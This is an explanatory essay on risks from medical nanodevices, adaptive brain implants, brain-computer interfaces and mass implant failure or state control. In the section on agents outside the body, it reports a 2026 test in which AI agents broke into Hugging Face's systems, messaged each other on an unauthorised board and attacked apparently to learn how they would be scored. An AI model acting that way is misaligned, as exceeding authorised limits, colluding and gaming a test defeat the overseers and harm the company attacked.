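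Then the devices start to exchange parts. Different treatments would use many of the same components, so a part from one might fit another. Goldstein imagines a device that cleans arteries and is meant to stop after a single use. In the same patient it meets a cancer device that runs on glucose, and the two combine into a hybrid that can crawl through the blood vessels for life. Or a damaged device might convert others to its own altered form, as prions do. (Prions are misfolded proteins that make normal proteins misfold too, and they cause mad cow disease.)

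Goldstein admits that each of these events is very unlikely for any one device. But he argues that with billions of devices in each patient, and perhaps tens of thousands of patients, one-in-a-million events become common.

He ends with a formula, A + B + C. A is a device that can survive and work inside a person, B is one that gets its energy from the body, and C is one that copies itself by self-assembly, meaning its parts come together without anyone placing them. He thought researchers were working on all three separately and that nobody intended to combine them.

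Nothing in this sequence requires a device to think. Freitas's sketches of medical nanorobots support this, though he disagrees with Goldstein about what they would be made of. He estimates that an artificial red blood cell would need a computer doing about 1,000 operations a second, while matching a human mind would take at least 10 trillion.

### The odds of several rare events

Goldstein is right that a single rare change becomes likely to occur somewhere when there are enough devices. If one device in a million changes in some way, a dose of a billion will contain about a thousand changed devices.

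A series of changes is much less likely than a single change. Suppose a device needs two independent changes, each with odds of one in a million. Only one device in a trillion will have both, so a dose of a billion devices has about one chance in 1,000 of containing one. Among 10,000 patients, there would be about ten such devices. If a device needs three such changes, the chance that even one of those patients receives one falls to about one in 100,000. These odds are invented for illustration, and Goldstein gives none.

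He supports the point with bacteria, in which researchers routinely see one-in-a-million events because they work with billions of organisms. But bacteria multiply, so one that acquires a useful mutation soon has millions of descendants, and the next rare event can happen to any of them. If a device that can't copy itself changes, there is still only one changed device, and the second rare event has to happen to that same device.

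### Jones's reply

Richard Jones, the physicist who writes Soft Machines, disputed an earlier step in the story. He thought it "completely implausible" that a device would stay attached to a cell for life. Living things constantly replace the molecules they are made of, so the device would soon be lost along with the molecule it was attached to.

He added in the comments that the grip would fail anyway. Molecules in a warm body constantly collide, with a typical energy of kT, Boltzmann's constant multiplied by the absolute temperature. The forces that let an antibody recognise its target are not many times stronger than this, so repeated collisions will eventually shake it loose.

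Jones's third objection was that the device has no store of information. An organism persists because it carries instructions for rebuilding itself. A device without instructions can't replace its worn parts. It also can't evolve, because evolution requires passing changes on to the next copy. Jones argued that self-assembly doesn't supply these instructions. Fatty molecules in water form a tiny bag by themselves, but they are settling into a state of rest, while a living thing must constantly use energy to stay out of that state.

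Goldstein replied in the same comments that molecules can last anywhere from minutes to years, and that a woman carries her eggs for decades. He also said that the body might be unable to reach the biological parts of a device, and so might not break them down at the normal rate.

His second point is good, because a protein sealed inside a synthetic shell might well outlast the same protein floating in the blood, and safety tests ought to check for this. His example of eggs is weaker support. An egg can last for decades, but the molecules on its surface are replaced during that time, and the device would be attached to one of those molecules. Jones's claim that binding is temporary holds for ordinary antibody binding, but damage might occasionally form a true chemical bond, which is far stronger. The device would then stay until the cell replaced that molecule or died.

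So a device might lodge in somebody for a long time, perhaps even in an egg. If that egg became a child, the device would be in one of two cells after the first division, then in one of four, and finally in one cell among trillions. It would reach a grandchild only if, at every division, it went into the cell that led to the right egg or sperm. Because the number of devices would never rise, they could trouble a few families but couldn't spread through a population. I think Jones's point about information is decisive here for most of Goldstein's story.

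The prion version of Goldstein's argument is harder to dismiss because it needs the fewest steps. Prions have no genes, but they spread because a misfolded protein can make other proteins misfold the same way. A damaged device that converted others wouldn't need to build copies of itself, since the other devices would already be in the body. The damage would be limited to the devices that doctors had put in. But if millions of people carried the same device, and a converted one could pass from person to person, each carrier would supply it with more devices to convert. Goldstein offers no mechanism for this and no evidence that any real device could do it, but designers could test for it.

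Jones also found a clear mistake in Goldstein's prediction of a new kind of pacemaker. The device would feed electrons directly into electron-conducting molecules in the membranes of heart cells, and Goldstein treated this as the point at which the border between living and nonliving matter would disappear. Jones said that heart cell membranes have no such molecules, because the cells' signals consist of ions (charged atoms) moving through channels. Goldstein defended the general importance of electrons in biology but didn't answer this objection.

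The critics also disagreed about precautions. Goldstein wanted researchers to define what they were making and test whether the body could alter it before using it outside the laboratory. Christine, in *Biologist expresses concerns about nanobiotech*, a post on the Foresight Institute's website, doubted that devices had to contain biological parts and suggested that a meeting of experts might recommend keeping such parts to a minimum. That would remove much of what Goldstein feared, since the danger he described begins with the altered antibody. Reason's *NanoBioEthics*, a reply to Goldstein's earlier warnings, predicted that change would come gradually and leave plenty of chances to correct mistakes, as when shops stopped using X-ray machines to measure feet. That correction worked because the machines stayed where people had put them, so this is a good answer only for devices that can't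 copy themselves.

### Mirror-image bacteria

Some biologists have warned about a replicator that would meet Jones's conditions. Many of the molecules of life could exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a pair of gloves, and all known organisms build their proteins and DNA from the same forms. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite ones. In December 2024 Adamala and 37 other scientists argued in *Confronting risks of mirror life* that such a bacterium might escape much of the immune system of people, animals and plants, because immune defences recognise invaders partly by the shape of their molecules. The viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not affect it either. They thought nobody could make one for at least a decade, and recommended that nobody try unless new evidence showed it to be safe. A mirror bacterium would have genes and a metabolism, so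 it could multiply and evolve, which Goldstein's damaged device could not. The warning also gives some support to a remark in Goldstein's Salon essay. Researchers had suggested making artificial organisms safe by giving them a genetic code incompatible with nature's, and he replied that this might equally describe "the ultimate biohazard". But mirror bacteria don't exist, so the danger is still a prediction, and nobody plans to put them into people as an enhancement.

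### Devices that exist

Jones wrote in 2006 that even the crudest self-replicating device was "many, many decades away". He listed three unsolved problems: how to store and copy information, what to use in place of the molecule that carries energy in cells, and how to design molecules that fold and change shape as intended. Biologists have since made great progress on designing such molecules, and the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry was awarded for work on predicting and designing protein structures. Medical devices have also progressed, but not towards copying themselves.

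Some of the smallest nanodevices are drug carriers made of folded DNA. Li and colleagues (2018), in *A DNA nanorobot functions as a cancer therapeutic in response to a molecular trigger in vivo*, described a tube about 90 nanometres long with a clotting enzyme inside. The tube opened when it met a protein found on the blood vessels of tumours, and the enzyme then blocked those vessels. It slowed tumour growth in mice, and the team tested its safety in miniature pigs. Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A DNA robotic switch with regulated autonomous display of cytotoxic ligand nanopatterns*, reported a carrier that exposed its cell-killing part only in acidic surroundings such as those of a tumour. It reduced tumour growth in mice by up to 70%. Neither carrier has a power supply, because contact with the target or the acid is enough to change its shape. They also don't copy themselves, because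 their DNA is a building material and they have no machinery for making another carrier.

Electronics can now travel in the blood. In November 2025 Deblina Sarkar's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published *A nonsurgical brain implant enabled through a cell–electronics hybrid for focal neuromodulation*. The researchers attached electronic devices smaller than a cell to white blood cells and injected them into the veins of mice. The cells carried the devices to an inflamed spot in the brain, where the devices stimulated nearby neurons. The devices ran on near-infrared light shone from outside the head, so they did nothing when the light was off. This is a hybrid of living and nonliving parts, of the general kind Goldstein predicted. But the devices can't copy themselves, and a white blood cell that divided would not produce a second device.

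Robots with their own computers are still much larger. In December 2025 a team from the universities of Pennsylvania and Michigan described one in *Microscopic robots that sense, think, act, and compute*. It measures roughly 0.2 by 0.3 by 0.05 millimetres, runs on light, and has a processor, a memory and a temperature sensor. It swims by creating an electric field that moves the surrounding liquid. It can't copy itself, and its need for light would make it hard to use deep inside a body. The team tested it in liquid in the laboratory, not in an animal.

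The nearest thing to a self-copying robot is made entirely of living cells. Kriegman and colleagues (2021), in *Kinematic self-replication in reconfigurable organisms*, found that small clumps of frog cells swimming in a dish pushed loose frog cells into piles, which grew into new swimming clumps. The copying lasted a few rounds at most, and only while the researchers supplied loose cells, so the clumps depended on their dish as Drexler's machine depended on its bottle.

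Of the elements in Goldstein's formula, A now exists in animals, at least for devices that work briefly or need light from outside. B exists at a far larger scale than a nanodevice, in a glucose-powered fuel cell that researchers had working inside rats by 2010. Chemists have had a very simple form of C since the 1990s. Joy mentions one example, a chain of 32 amino acids that helps to form more copies of itself from ready-made fragments that chemists provide. To serve as C in Goldstein's formula, it would have to make those fragments from substances in blood.

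## Implants with computers that choose what to do

Nobody has built a nanodevice that copies itself in the body, but some brain stimulators already adjust their own output. In 2026, a man used his brain implant to give orders to an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on a computer by itself. These devices differ a lot in how much they choose and in whether the wearer can stop them.

### What "thinks for itself" can mean

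A device that "thinks for itself" could be doing any of several things, listed here from the least choice to the most.

| What the device does | Where its rule comes from | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Gives a fixed output | Designers and doctors | Fixed-rate pacemaker |
| Waits for a set pattern, then gives a set response | Doctors | Implanted defibrillator, responsive epilepsy stimulator |
| Adjusts its output to what it measures | Doctors, who also set the limits | Adaptive brain stimulator for Parkinson's disease |
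| Learns from its wearer | Software, using the wearer's own recordings | Speech decoder |
| Pursues an objective by steps nobody specified | Software, which works out the steps as it goes | AI agent on an ordinary computer (no implant does this) |

Doctors program a defibrillator with the heart rhythms that count as dangerous. When it detects one, it shocks the heart without waiting for the wearer's approval, because a person whose heart has stopped pumping can lose consciousness within seconds. The epilepsy stimulator sits in the skull, with leads in the brain. When it detects electrical activity that a doctor has marked as the likely start of a seizure, it sends a short burst of pulses, which the wearer usually doesn't feel. Both devices choose little beyond when to act. Holding a magnet over either device generally suspends it, but a wearer who has passed out can't do this.

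An implant that makes more choices isn't always more dangerous. A defibrillator that misreads a heartbeat can give a conscious person a painful shock, while a speech decoder that misreads a word may only embarrass someone. The danger also depends on whether the device sends signals into the brain or only reads them, and whether the wearer can stop it in time.

### Stimulation that adjusts itself

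Conventional deep brain stimulation treats Parkinson's disease with steady pulses from electrodes deep in the brain. An adaptive stimulator also measures beta, a brain rhythm of 13 to 30 cycles a second that tends to be stronger when a patient's movements are slow and stiff. It strengthens the pulses when beta rises and weakens them when beta falls.

The largest test so far is the ADAPT-PD trial, which Bronte-Stewart, Beudel and colleagues (2025) reported in *Long-Term Personalized Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson Disease*. They enrolled 68 people in the United States, Canada and Europe who were stable on continuous stimulation. The device could follow two rules. With a single threshold, it reacted quickly to bursts of beta that crossed the threshold. With two thresholds, it changed the pulses over several minutes to keep beta between them. People who could tolerate both versions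 used each at home for 30 days, in random order and without knowing which was which.

Patients kept diaries of the hours in which their symptoms were under control and they had no troublesome involuntary movements. A patient met the goal if they lost less than two of those hours a day on adaptive stimulation compared with continuous stimulation, so the trial mainly tested whether adaptive stimulation was nearly as good. The researchers chose the two-hour limit after the trial had begun. With two thresholds 91% of patients met the goal, and with one threshold 79% did.

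Koeglsperger, Scherer and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease*, point out further weaknesses. About a third of those enrolled were left out of the analysis because they couldn't tolerate adaptive stimulation or their brain signals were too poor. Patients knew when they had switched from continuous to adaptive stimulation, which could have affected what they wrote in their diaries. The benefit also varied between patients. With two thresholds, 22 patients did better than on continuous stimulation and 13 did worse, while with one threshold, 13 did better and 16 did worse. A study of walking problems, summarised in *Proceedings of the 13th annual deep brain stimulation think tank*, found adaptive and continuous stimulation equivalent.

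Clinicians picked the signal, the thresholds and the range of pulse strengths, and the device chose only the strength within that range from moment to moment. Nobody could approve each change, because some of the bursts the device reacted to lasted little more than half a second. But patients could reject a whole mode, and at the end they chose whether to stay on adaptive stimulation. Of the 45 who entered the long-term phase, 44 continued with it.

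Even a device with so little choice can respond to false signals. Koeglsperger and colleagues warn that the heart's electrical signal or an ordinary movement can contaminate the beta recording, making the device raise or lower the pulses needlessly. In *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease*, Busch, Kaplan and colleagues (2025) report that they had to correct for such signals when they programmed a commercial version for eight patients, six of whom still chose to keep it.

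*Superintelligence, Superintimate*, an essay hosted by MIT, raises a different worry, that a stimulator that keeps revising its own rule by trial and error could drift unnoticed away from the behaviour that regulators approved. The essay calls this kind of learning the dominant approach in adaptive stimulation, but the stimulators in ADAPT-PD followed thresholds that clinicians had set. Such drift is a reasonable worry for later designs.

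### A machine that picks the words

Implants that only read the brain already routinely learn from the wearer. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes a 45-year-old man with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. Surgeons placed four small arrays with 64 electrodes each in the part of his brain that controls speech. Over nearly two years he used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours, talked to family and friends, and kept a full-time job.

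As the man tries to speak, a neural network estimates every 80 milliseconds which speech sounds he is attempting. A language model then finds the most likely sequence of words from a vocabulary of more than 125,000. The man decides what to say, but the software chooses between words when his brain signals are ambiguous. It also recalibrates itself in the background as the signals change.

After each sentence he could correct the text with his eyes or a cursor, and he rated how well it matched what he had meant. Of 183,060 sentences, 53.3% came out right, he corrected 12.9%, and 26.1% were mostly right. The remaining 7.7% or so were wrong. He could therefore overrule the machine, but correcting took effort, and roughly 48,000 sentences remained only mostly right. (He had no correction screen for the first seven months or so.)

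A listener may not spot the errors, because a language model tends to produce fluent English. He rated the sentence "he was also creating a video game for killer whales" mostly correct, but a listener would have had to ask him which part was wrong.

Neuralink, the implant company that Elon Musk co-founded, also trains its brain-reading software on its participants. According to The News International's *Neuralink brain implant trials reach 50,000 hours*, the company transferred a model trained on one participant to another, keeping 99% of it unchanged, and the model worked better than the software the second participant had been using.

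### An assistant that guesses the goal

Other software fills in actions much as the speech decoder fills in words. In *Non-invasive brain-machine interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (2024), Lee, Lee and colleagues built software assistants for people who controlled a cursor or a robot arm through a cap that records electrical activity from the scalp. Signals from a cap are too crude to steer an arm precisely to a cup. But if a camera shows a cup and the user signals "forward", the software can infer that the user probably wants a drink and help the arm pick the cup up. It would make the same guess, wrongly, if the user wanted to push the cup away.

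Four people tested the system, one of them paralysed from the waist down. Scimex's *AI could help brain-computer interfaces assist people with paralysis* reports that the assistant made the paralysed man perform almost four times as well. According to UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025), he used the arm to move four blocks in about six and a half minutes, a task he couldn't complete without the assistant. The supplement to *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (2025) reports that in a simpler task with one block, the four participants together succeeded in 73 of 112 attempts with the assistant and 25 of 112 without it. The paralysed man succeeded in 10 of 32 attempts with it and none without.

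The arm's assistant followed a simple rule. It picked up a block whenever the hand came within 2.54 centimetres of it, and put the block down when it came that close to a marked target. Users steered the arm but didn't approve each grasp. In one early trial the arm took the wrong block, which delayed the user by about five seconds. Users could undo such errors by picking the block up again, and the researchers had confined the arm to one area of the table. The cursor's assistant had more freedom, because it had learned by trial and error how to steer towards likely targets. The researchers had still chosen its task and what counted as success.

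People don't always prefer more help from a device. *Semi-Autonomous Robotic Arm Reaching With Hybrid Gaze–Brain Machine Interface* (2020) notes that machines with a lot of autonomy can outperform direct control from the brain, yet users have preferred to keep more control. Good hours were the official measure in ADAPT-PD, but patients were almost as likely to choose an adaptive mode that gave them fewer good hours as one that gave them more. Koeglsperger and colleagues suggest that the patients may have valued steadiness or a sense of control, which the diaries didn't record. A device that maximised good hours would have overridden many of these choices.

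### The wrong objective

Suppose a future stimulator for depression tries different settings and keeps whichever produces the highest mood score. The wearer is a teacher who wants to go back to work and see more of her children. With setting A, her mood scores 9 out of 10, but she spends most days on the sofa and would rate progress towards her own aims at 3. With setting B, her mood scores 7 and she would rate her progress at 6. The device works as its designers intended and keeps setting A, because it compares only mood scores.

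An obvious repair is to measure both and combine them. If mood counts for a share w of the total and her aims count for the rest, the totals are

A: 9w + 3(1 − w) = 3 + 6w

B: 7w + 6(1 − w) = 6 + w

Setting B scores higher, 6.5 to 6, if the two count equally. But A scores higher again when w rises above 0.6, so a fairly small change in the weighting reverses the result. Somebody has to choose w, and the right value may differ between patients. Mood is also much easier to measure than progress towards a person's aims, which gives designers a reason to rely on it too heavily.

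Limits on the current wouldn't solve the problem either. *Superintelligence, Superintimate* proposes that a learning stimulator should stay within voltages and frequencies that regulators have approved, with a clinical review if it goes outside them. That would protect the teacher from a harmful dose, but both settings could be well within the approved limits, so the device could choose the wrong one without triggering a review.

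The implant's objective might also suit someone other than the wearer. In *AI as IA*, Erler and Müller (2025) warn that a company could program decision-advice software to nudge users towards whatever suits the company. A person can at least read bad advice and reject it, whereas a stimulator could change how an option feels before the person has considered it.

### When the device affects the judge

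People normally correct a bad objective by noticing a problem and complaining. If setting A makes the teacher so content that she no longer minds missing work, she won't complain. If asked whether she is satisfied, she will say yes, and the device may record her answer as further evidence that it chose well. An artificial hip may also fail without the patient noticing for a while, but it doesn't make the pain seem unimportant.

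Doctors have seen something close to this with ordinary stimulators. *How Happy Is Too Happy?* (Synofzik, Schlaepfer and Fins, 2012) describes a German man who had an electrode in a brain region involved in reward, to treat his obsessive-compulsive disorder and anxiety. While his doctors tested different voltages, he said that one of the higher ones made him overwhelmingly happy, even too happy, and they settled on a lower one. He later asked them to turn it up to make him a bit happier. They refused, whereas a device built to maximise his happiness score would have raised the voltage.

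In 2004 Leentjens and colleagues described a harder case in a Dutch medical journal. A 62-year-old man with severe Parkinson's disease became manic under stimulation and ran up large debts. Without stimulation he thought clearly but was bedridden. His doctors turned the stimulator off, judged him able to decide for himself, and asked what he wanted. He chose to have it on and to live in a psychiatric hospital. They could consult him this way because the device had an off switch and his judgement was sound without stimulation. A severely depressed patient might have no neutral state in which to decide, since the illness can distort judgement too.

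Stimulation can also alter preferences unrelated to the illness. Mantione, Figee and Denys (2014) reported on a man with obsessive-compulsive disorder who developed a strong liking for Johnny Cash's songs after his treatment began. Nobody had predicted this harmless change, which reversed whenever the stimulation stopped.

These cases show that stimulation can change what a person wants, but they do not show how often this happens. Doctors write up unusual patients, and the drugs that people take for Parkinson's disease can themselves cause gambling and other impulsive behaviour. Gilbert, Viaña and Ineichen (2021), in *Deflating the "DBS causes personality changes" bubble*, reviewed the literature and argued that ethicists' claims about personality change went well beyond the evidence. The cases are evidence that pursuing a badly chosen objective in the brain is risky. But a doctor had set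 the output of all three stimulators, so the cases do not show how often a device would choose such an objective itself.

*Superintelligence, Superintimate* claims that going from stabilising a patient's mood to nudging it presents "no practical obstacles". This seems too strong. In 2021 a team in San Francisco reported on one woman with severe depression whose device stimulated her brain when it detected a pattern linked to her symptoms. Finding that pattern, which was specific to her, took days of recording from temporary electrodes. The device responded to it in a fixed way, up to a daily limit on stimulation. To nudge her towards a particular choice, it would also have needed to detect that she was considering that choice, which is much harder.

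### Who has an implant in late 2026

Well over 100,000 people have had deep brain stimulators, but the number with brain-computer interfaces is probably in the low hundreds, though there is no public register. Nearly all the people with these interfaces are volunteers with paralysis or severe speech problems. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), a running summary last updated on 30 October 2026, gives Neuralink's latest figure as 21 participants at the end of January. The number is probably higher now, since Neuralink was operating on several people a month in 2025.

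| Developer | Shown in people | Announced |
|---|---|---|
| Neuralink (United States) | Control of cursors, phones and a robot arm; speech, in early tests | Restoring sight; eventually merging people with AI |
| Synchron (United States) | Ten volunteers by 2025, who selected items on a screen with electrodes in a blood vessel | A larger trial; an AI model trained on brain recordings |
| Merge Labs (United States) | Nothing by its launch in January 2026 | Reaching neurons with molecules and ultrasound instead of electrodes |
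| Chinese developers | Paralysed people grasping objects with a powered glove; cursor control and computer games | A government plan for a world-class industry by 2030 |

Synchron mounts its electrodes on a stent-like mesh, which doctors slide through a vein until it lies beside the part of the brain that controls movement. This version of the stent has developed towards a computer rather than towards living tissue, as Goldstein expected it to. The Chinese glove works with an implant called NEO, whose electrodes rest on the brain's outer membrane. РБК-Україна's *Управління iPhone силою думки* refers to its launch in China. According to Tesla Mag, no country's regulator has approved Neuralink's implant.

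None of these systems offers much to a healthy person. By Neuralink's figures, an able-bodied person using a mouse transmits eight to ten bits a second on average. Several participants have reached that range and one has slightly exceeded it, so the best implant users do about as well as an able-bodied person with a mouse. Card and colleagues' speech system averages 56 words a minute, perhaps a third as fast as ordinary conversation. Erler and Müller would still count controlling a machine by thought as a new ability, which makes these patients enhanced in one respect. Hardly any of them meet the stricter test of doing something better than people normally can.

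No company or research group appears to have put such an interface into a healthy person's brain as an enhancement. Warwick's electrodes were in his arm. The nearest case is that of the neurologist Philip Kennedy. His earlier system, described in *Homo Technologicus*, let a paralysed patient spell words with two electrodes. In 2014 Kennedy, who was healthy, had surgeons in Belize put electrodes into his brain to record speech signals for his research, not to gain a new ability. He temporarily lost his speech, and surgeons removed much of the implant within months.

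### Agents outside the body

The most capable software connected to an implant runs on a separate computer. According to CHIP's *Neuralink połączył mózg człowieka ze sztuczną inteligencją. Pacjent zaczął nią sterować* (2026), engineers visiting one participant in Neuralink's speech trial connected his implant to Grok, an AI system from Musk's company xAI. He silently says "Hey Neuralink" and then a command, and the agent carries it out on the connected computer. One person has tried this prototype, and Neuralink has published no figures on how often it gets a command right.

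This system does pursue an objective by steps nobody specified, because the agent picks them. But while the man's implant records from his brain, the agent acts on a computer outside his head, where he can see the results and stop it if he notices in time.

Another change from the same visit was software that detects when the man means to speak, so nobody has to press a physical button any more to start and stop the decoding of speech. This helps a person who is losing the use of his muscles, but it also weakens a check on the system, because the button press confirmed that he wanted the machine to act. Erler and Müller ask whether a person is fully responsible for a command that began as an automatic thought. That question becomes more pressing when an agent can turn the command into a sent message or a deleted file.

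AI agents acted well outside their authorised limits in 2026. In July, during a test of their hacking abilities, agents from OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seem to have attacked mainly to find out how the test would be scored. The agents resemble the stimulator that pursues a mood score, except that they also found routes to their goal that their makers had tried to close.

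The incident is good evidence that capable software can pursue a goal by unauthorised means, and that a barrier can fail when many copies of the software try to get past it. It is weak evidence about implants, since no implant is known to run comparable software. An adaptive stimulator can only change the strength of a pulse, not send messages or write programs. Power is one obstacle to running more capable software, because an implant has a small battery and its heat warms the surrounding tissue. Koeglsperger and colleagues note that just measuring brain signals can raise a stimulator's power use by up to 15%, about as much as adaptive stimulation saved in ADAPT-PD.

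But the software wouldn't have to fit inside the skull. An agent on a phone could send settings to a simple stimulator by radio, so the implant's battery would hardly limit the software. At present, stimulators that act on the brain follow simple rules, while software that works out its own steps receives signals from the brain but sends none back. Combining the two would create the autonomous device that the argument describes, and it could affect the judgement of the person best placed to object. A limit on the current, built into the implant's circuits where no software could change it, would still prevent an overdose, but it wouldn't stop the agent from choosing setting A.

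## Failure, attack and state control when many people carry connected implants

A stimulator that applied the wrong setting to one teacher would harm her and perhaps her family. If a million people had the same stimulator running the same software, many of them might get the wrong setting in the same week. Engineers call it a common-mode failure when many devices fail at once from one shared cause. This is the simplest way for harm to spread from individuals to a population, because the devices don't have to copy themselves or be especially sophisticated. The shared cause could be an accident or an attack, and a government that controlled the software could harm many people without any fault in the devices.

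### A million wearers

Suppose a million people have a brain implant, and each implant has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in a given year. If the failures are independent, about 1,000 implants will fail each year, or roughly three a day. The yearly total will almost always be between 900 and 1,100, so hospitals can plan for it.

Now suppose that the only danger is a shared fault, such as a bad software update, with a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of disabling every implant. The expected number of failures is

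1,000,000 × 1/10,000 = 100 a year

On average, this looks ten times safer. But in nearly every year no implants would fail, and in the bad year a million people would need help at once. If the implants failed independently, the chance of all million failing in the same year would be 1 in 10^3,000,000.

With ten makers instead of one, each supplying 100,000 people and each with its own 1 in 10,000 annual chance of a shared fault, the average is still 100 failures a year. Some maker's implants would fail together about once in 1,000 years instead of once in 10,000, but the failure would affect 100,000 people instead of a million.

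This helps only if the makers' products are separate underneath. *Cyber Risks to Next-Gen Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Schroder, Sirbu and colleagues, 2025) mentions URGENT/11, a set of 11 flaws in a software component that many medical devices used. If ten brands of implant shared a flawed component, they could all fail together.

The harm also depends on what the implant does. If a speech decoder stops working, the user loses a way to talk, but the brain is unaffected. If a pacemaker stops, a patient who depends on it may die. Bad settings on a stimulator that keeps running could be harder to detect than either failure. If an update made everyone's stimulator give a little more weight to mood, many patients like the teacher would end up on the sofa but report feeling better, so the company might count the update as a success.

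### How far a shared failure could reach

A shared failure harms wearers and the people who depend on them. A fault that killed a million wearers would kill about one in 8,000 people worldwide, which would not threaten the species. If 99% of people had the same implant and it killed them all on the same day, about 80 million people would survive, roughly the population of Germany. Extinction would require an even larger share of people to have the implant, or another cause that killed the survivors.

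Schroder and colleagues warn that an attack on a standard brain-computer interface could incapacitate the people who run critical infrastructure. Survivors might then lose electricity, clean water and food deliveries, which could multiply the deaths. The paper doesn't estimate how likely this is, and societies have survived the loss of much of their infrastructure in wars. An employer such as a power station could also reduce the danger cheaply by making sure its staff didn't all have the same implant.

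### The pacemaker recall of 2017

The FDA's *Firmware Update to Address Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities* (2017) warned that security flaws in certain Abbott pacemakers could let an intruder reprogram them with commercially available equipment. The intruder could drain the battery or make the device pace the heart wrongly. The agency knew of no patient harmed as a result of the flaws. About 465,000 Americans had the affected pacemakers, and ITPro's *Pacemakers get update after security flaw found* put the total number of affected devices at about 750,000.

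Although this was officially a recall, patients could keep their pacemakers. They went to a clinic, where staff could install new software in about three minutes while the pacemaker ran in a backup mode. According to Nextgov's *FDA alerts on pacemaker recall for cyber flaw* (2017), Josh Corman of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told the news outlet FCW that earlier recalls of this kind had never affected implanted devices.

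The repair was itself risky. In the manufacturer's earlier updates, 0.003% of devices had stopped working completely and 0.023% had lost their settings. At those rates, updating all 465,000 pacemakers would disable about 14 and erase the settings of about 107 more. The FDA therefore told doctors to weigh the update for each patient and, for those who couldn't manage without pacing, to consider doing it where a replacement was available.

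The recall is good evidence that hundreds of thousands of implants can share one flaw, but much weaker evidence that anyone could have attacked them all together. A pacemaker's radio has a short range, so an attacker would have had to approach patients individually or break into a system that communicated with many of them. The lack of known harm is only partly reassuring, because an attack that drained a battery could look like an ordinary fault.

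Many implants can also share a fault that no attacker caused. In 2018 Abbott updated the software in some of its implanted defibrillators. Patients had over 350,000 of these devices, according to JD Supra, a legal news site. Some of the models had already been part of a 2016 recall because their batteries could run down too early (American Hospital Association, 2018).

### The security of brain implants

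Schroder and colleagues, most of them at Yale, analysed how someone might attack a typical brain-computer interface with a wireless connection. They did not test any devices. They concluded that remote access was a greater worry than physical tampering, which they thought unlikely because the implant is inside the body. Some older medical devices treat anyone who connects as authorised. An attacker might also make the interface's software misinterpret brain signals by changing what the wearer sees or hears, without connecting to the implant.

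The paper also cites a 2020 survey of eight designs, only one of which encrypted its data. Encryption uses some of an implant's limited power, but that design stayed within its power limit. Most of the other seven were research chips, and Neuralink had not yet put its device into a person, though the paper describes all seven as leading products on the market. The survey is therefore weak evidence about the security of the implants that people have in 2026.

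According to the paper, a breach of a standard system "would affect millions of users simultaneously", and attackers might harvest thoughts and memories from a whole population. But at most a few hundred people have such interfaces, and none can read out a person's memories. The number of people with deep brain stimulators, which do send current into the brain, is much closer to the number in the pacemaker case.

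The paper recommends wireless updates, so that patients receive repairs without surgery, but also as few network connections as possible. These recommendations are in tension because a connection that can deliver a repair to a million people can also deliver a mistake. The paper proposes checking each update for tampering and returning automatically to the last version that worked. A company could also update 1,000 people's implants first and wait a month. Any fault that appeared within the month would affect only those 1,000 people, but a fault that took three years to appear, as many ASR hip failures did, would still reach everyone.

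### Rafferty's argument about dictatorship

A government that already controls an implant doesn't need to break into it. Jack Rafferty (2021), co-founder of the charity LEEP, argued that brain-computer interfaces could make permanent worldwide totalitarianism more likely. He called them an existential risk factor, meaning something that raises the chance of an existential catastrophe without necessarily being one itself.

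Rafferty argues that dictators can watch what people do, but careful opponents can still hide their thoughts. An implant that read attitudes and intentions would expose even officials who had kept their doubts to themselves. The government could then use stimulation to punish disloyal thoughts with pain or fear, or to reward obedience. It could also prevent dissent from forming by making people feel affection for the leader and blocking their anger at the state. He thinks captured rebels would lead the police to their friends after an operation.

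He then explains how this kind of rule might spread. At present, democracies sometimes collapse and dictatorships sometimes become free. If implants prevented revolt and nuclear weapons deterred invasion, countries could still fall into dictatorship but could no longer get out of it.

A simple model shows why this matters. Suppose a free country has a 1% chance each year of becoming a dictatorship, and a dictatorship has a 2% chance each year of becoming free. In the long run, about a third of countries will be dictatorships at any one time:

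1% / (1% + 2%) = 1/3

If the chance of escape falls to zero, the share of countries still free shrinks every year. Starting with every country free, about 37% would remain free after a century and 13% after two. These rates are invented, but any steady risk of collapse would eventually push the share toward zero if no country could escape.

### His estimates

The 2021 article contains no probabilities, but an earlier version that Rafferty published online in 2020 gave two sets for the following 100 years.

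| Step | Cautious estimate | Higher estimate | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies develop capable interfaces and many people get them | 70% | 85% | Surveys of researchers; a comparison with human-level AI |
| Some country uses them to control much of its population | 30% | 70% | 91 countries under authoritarian or hybrid regimes in 2019, and the advantage to their rulers |
| This kind of rule spreads worldwide | 5% | 10% | Conquest is unlikely, but countries could fall one by one |
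| It reaches practically everyone | 90% | 95% | The regimes would pursue those who were still free |
| It lasts indefinitely | 90% | 95% | Hardly anyone could rebel |
| All five | 0.85% | 5.4% | The five figures multiplied together |

He rounded the cautious total to 1% and compared it with the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of about 0.1% for an existential catastrophe from nuclear war over a similar period. One reader replied that other estimates for nuclear war are ten or a hundred times higher than Ord's.

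Rafferty also said that interfaces would almost double the risk of lasting world totalitarianism. He started from the economist Bryan Caplan's estimate of 5% over 1,000 years and spread it evenly to get 0.5% a century. But Caplan had discussed how brain scanning could help dictators, so his figure may already include part of the danger Rafferty added.

The first step has the weakest basis. In a survey published in 2011, 86% of researchers expected some kind of interface for healthy people to be on sale within ten years. Headbands that measure electrical activity through the scalp would count and are already on sale, but they are far from able to detect disloyalty. Rafferty also argued that the necessary interfaces would be easier to build than human-level AI, which respondents to another survey of the time gave a 50% chance of arriving by 2100. A commenter who had looked into the subject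 at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute thought AI would be easier, because reading and controlling minds would take difficult experiments on living brains. If human-level AI came first, a dictator would have other ways to watch people, and other countries would have new ways to resist.

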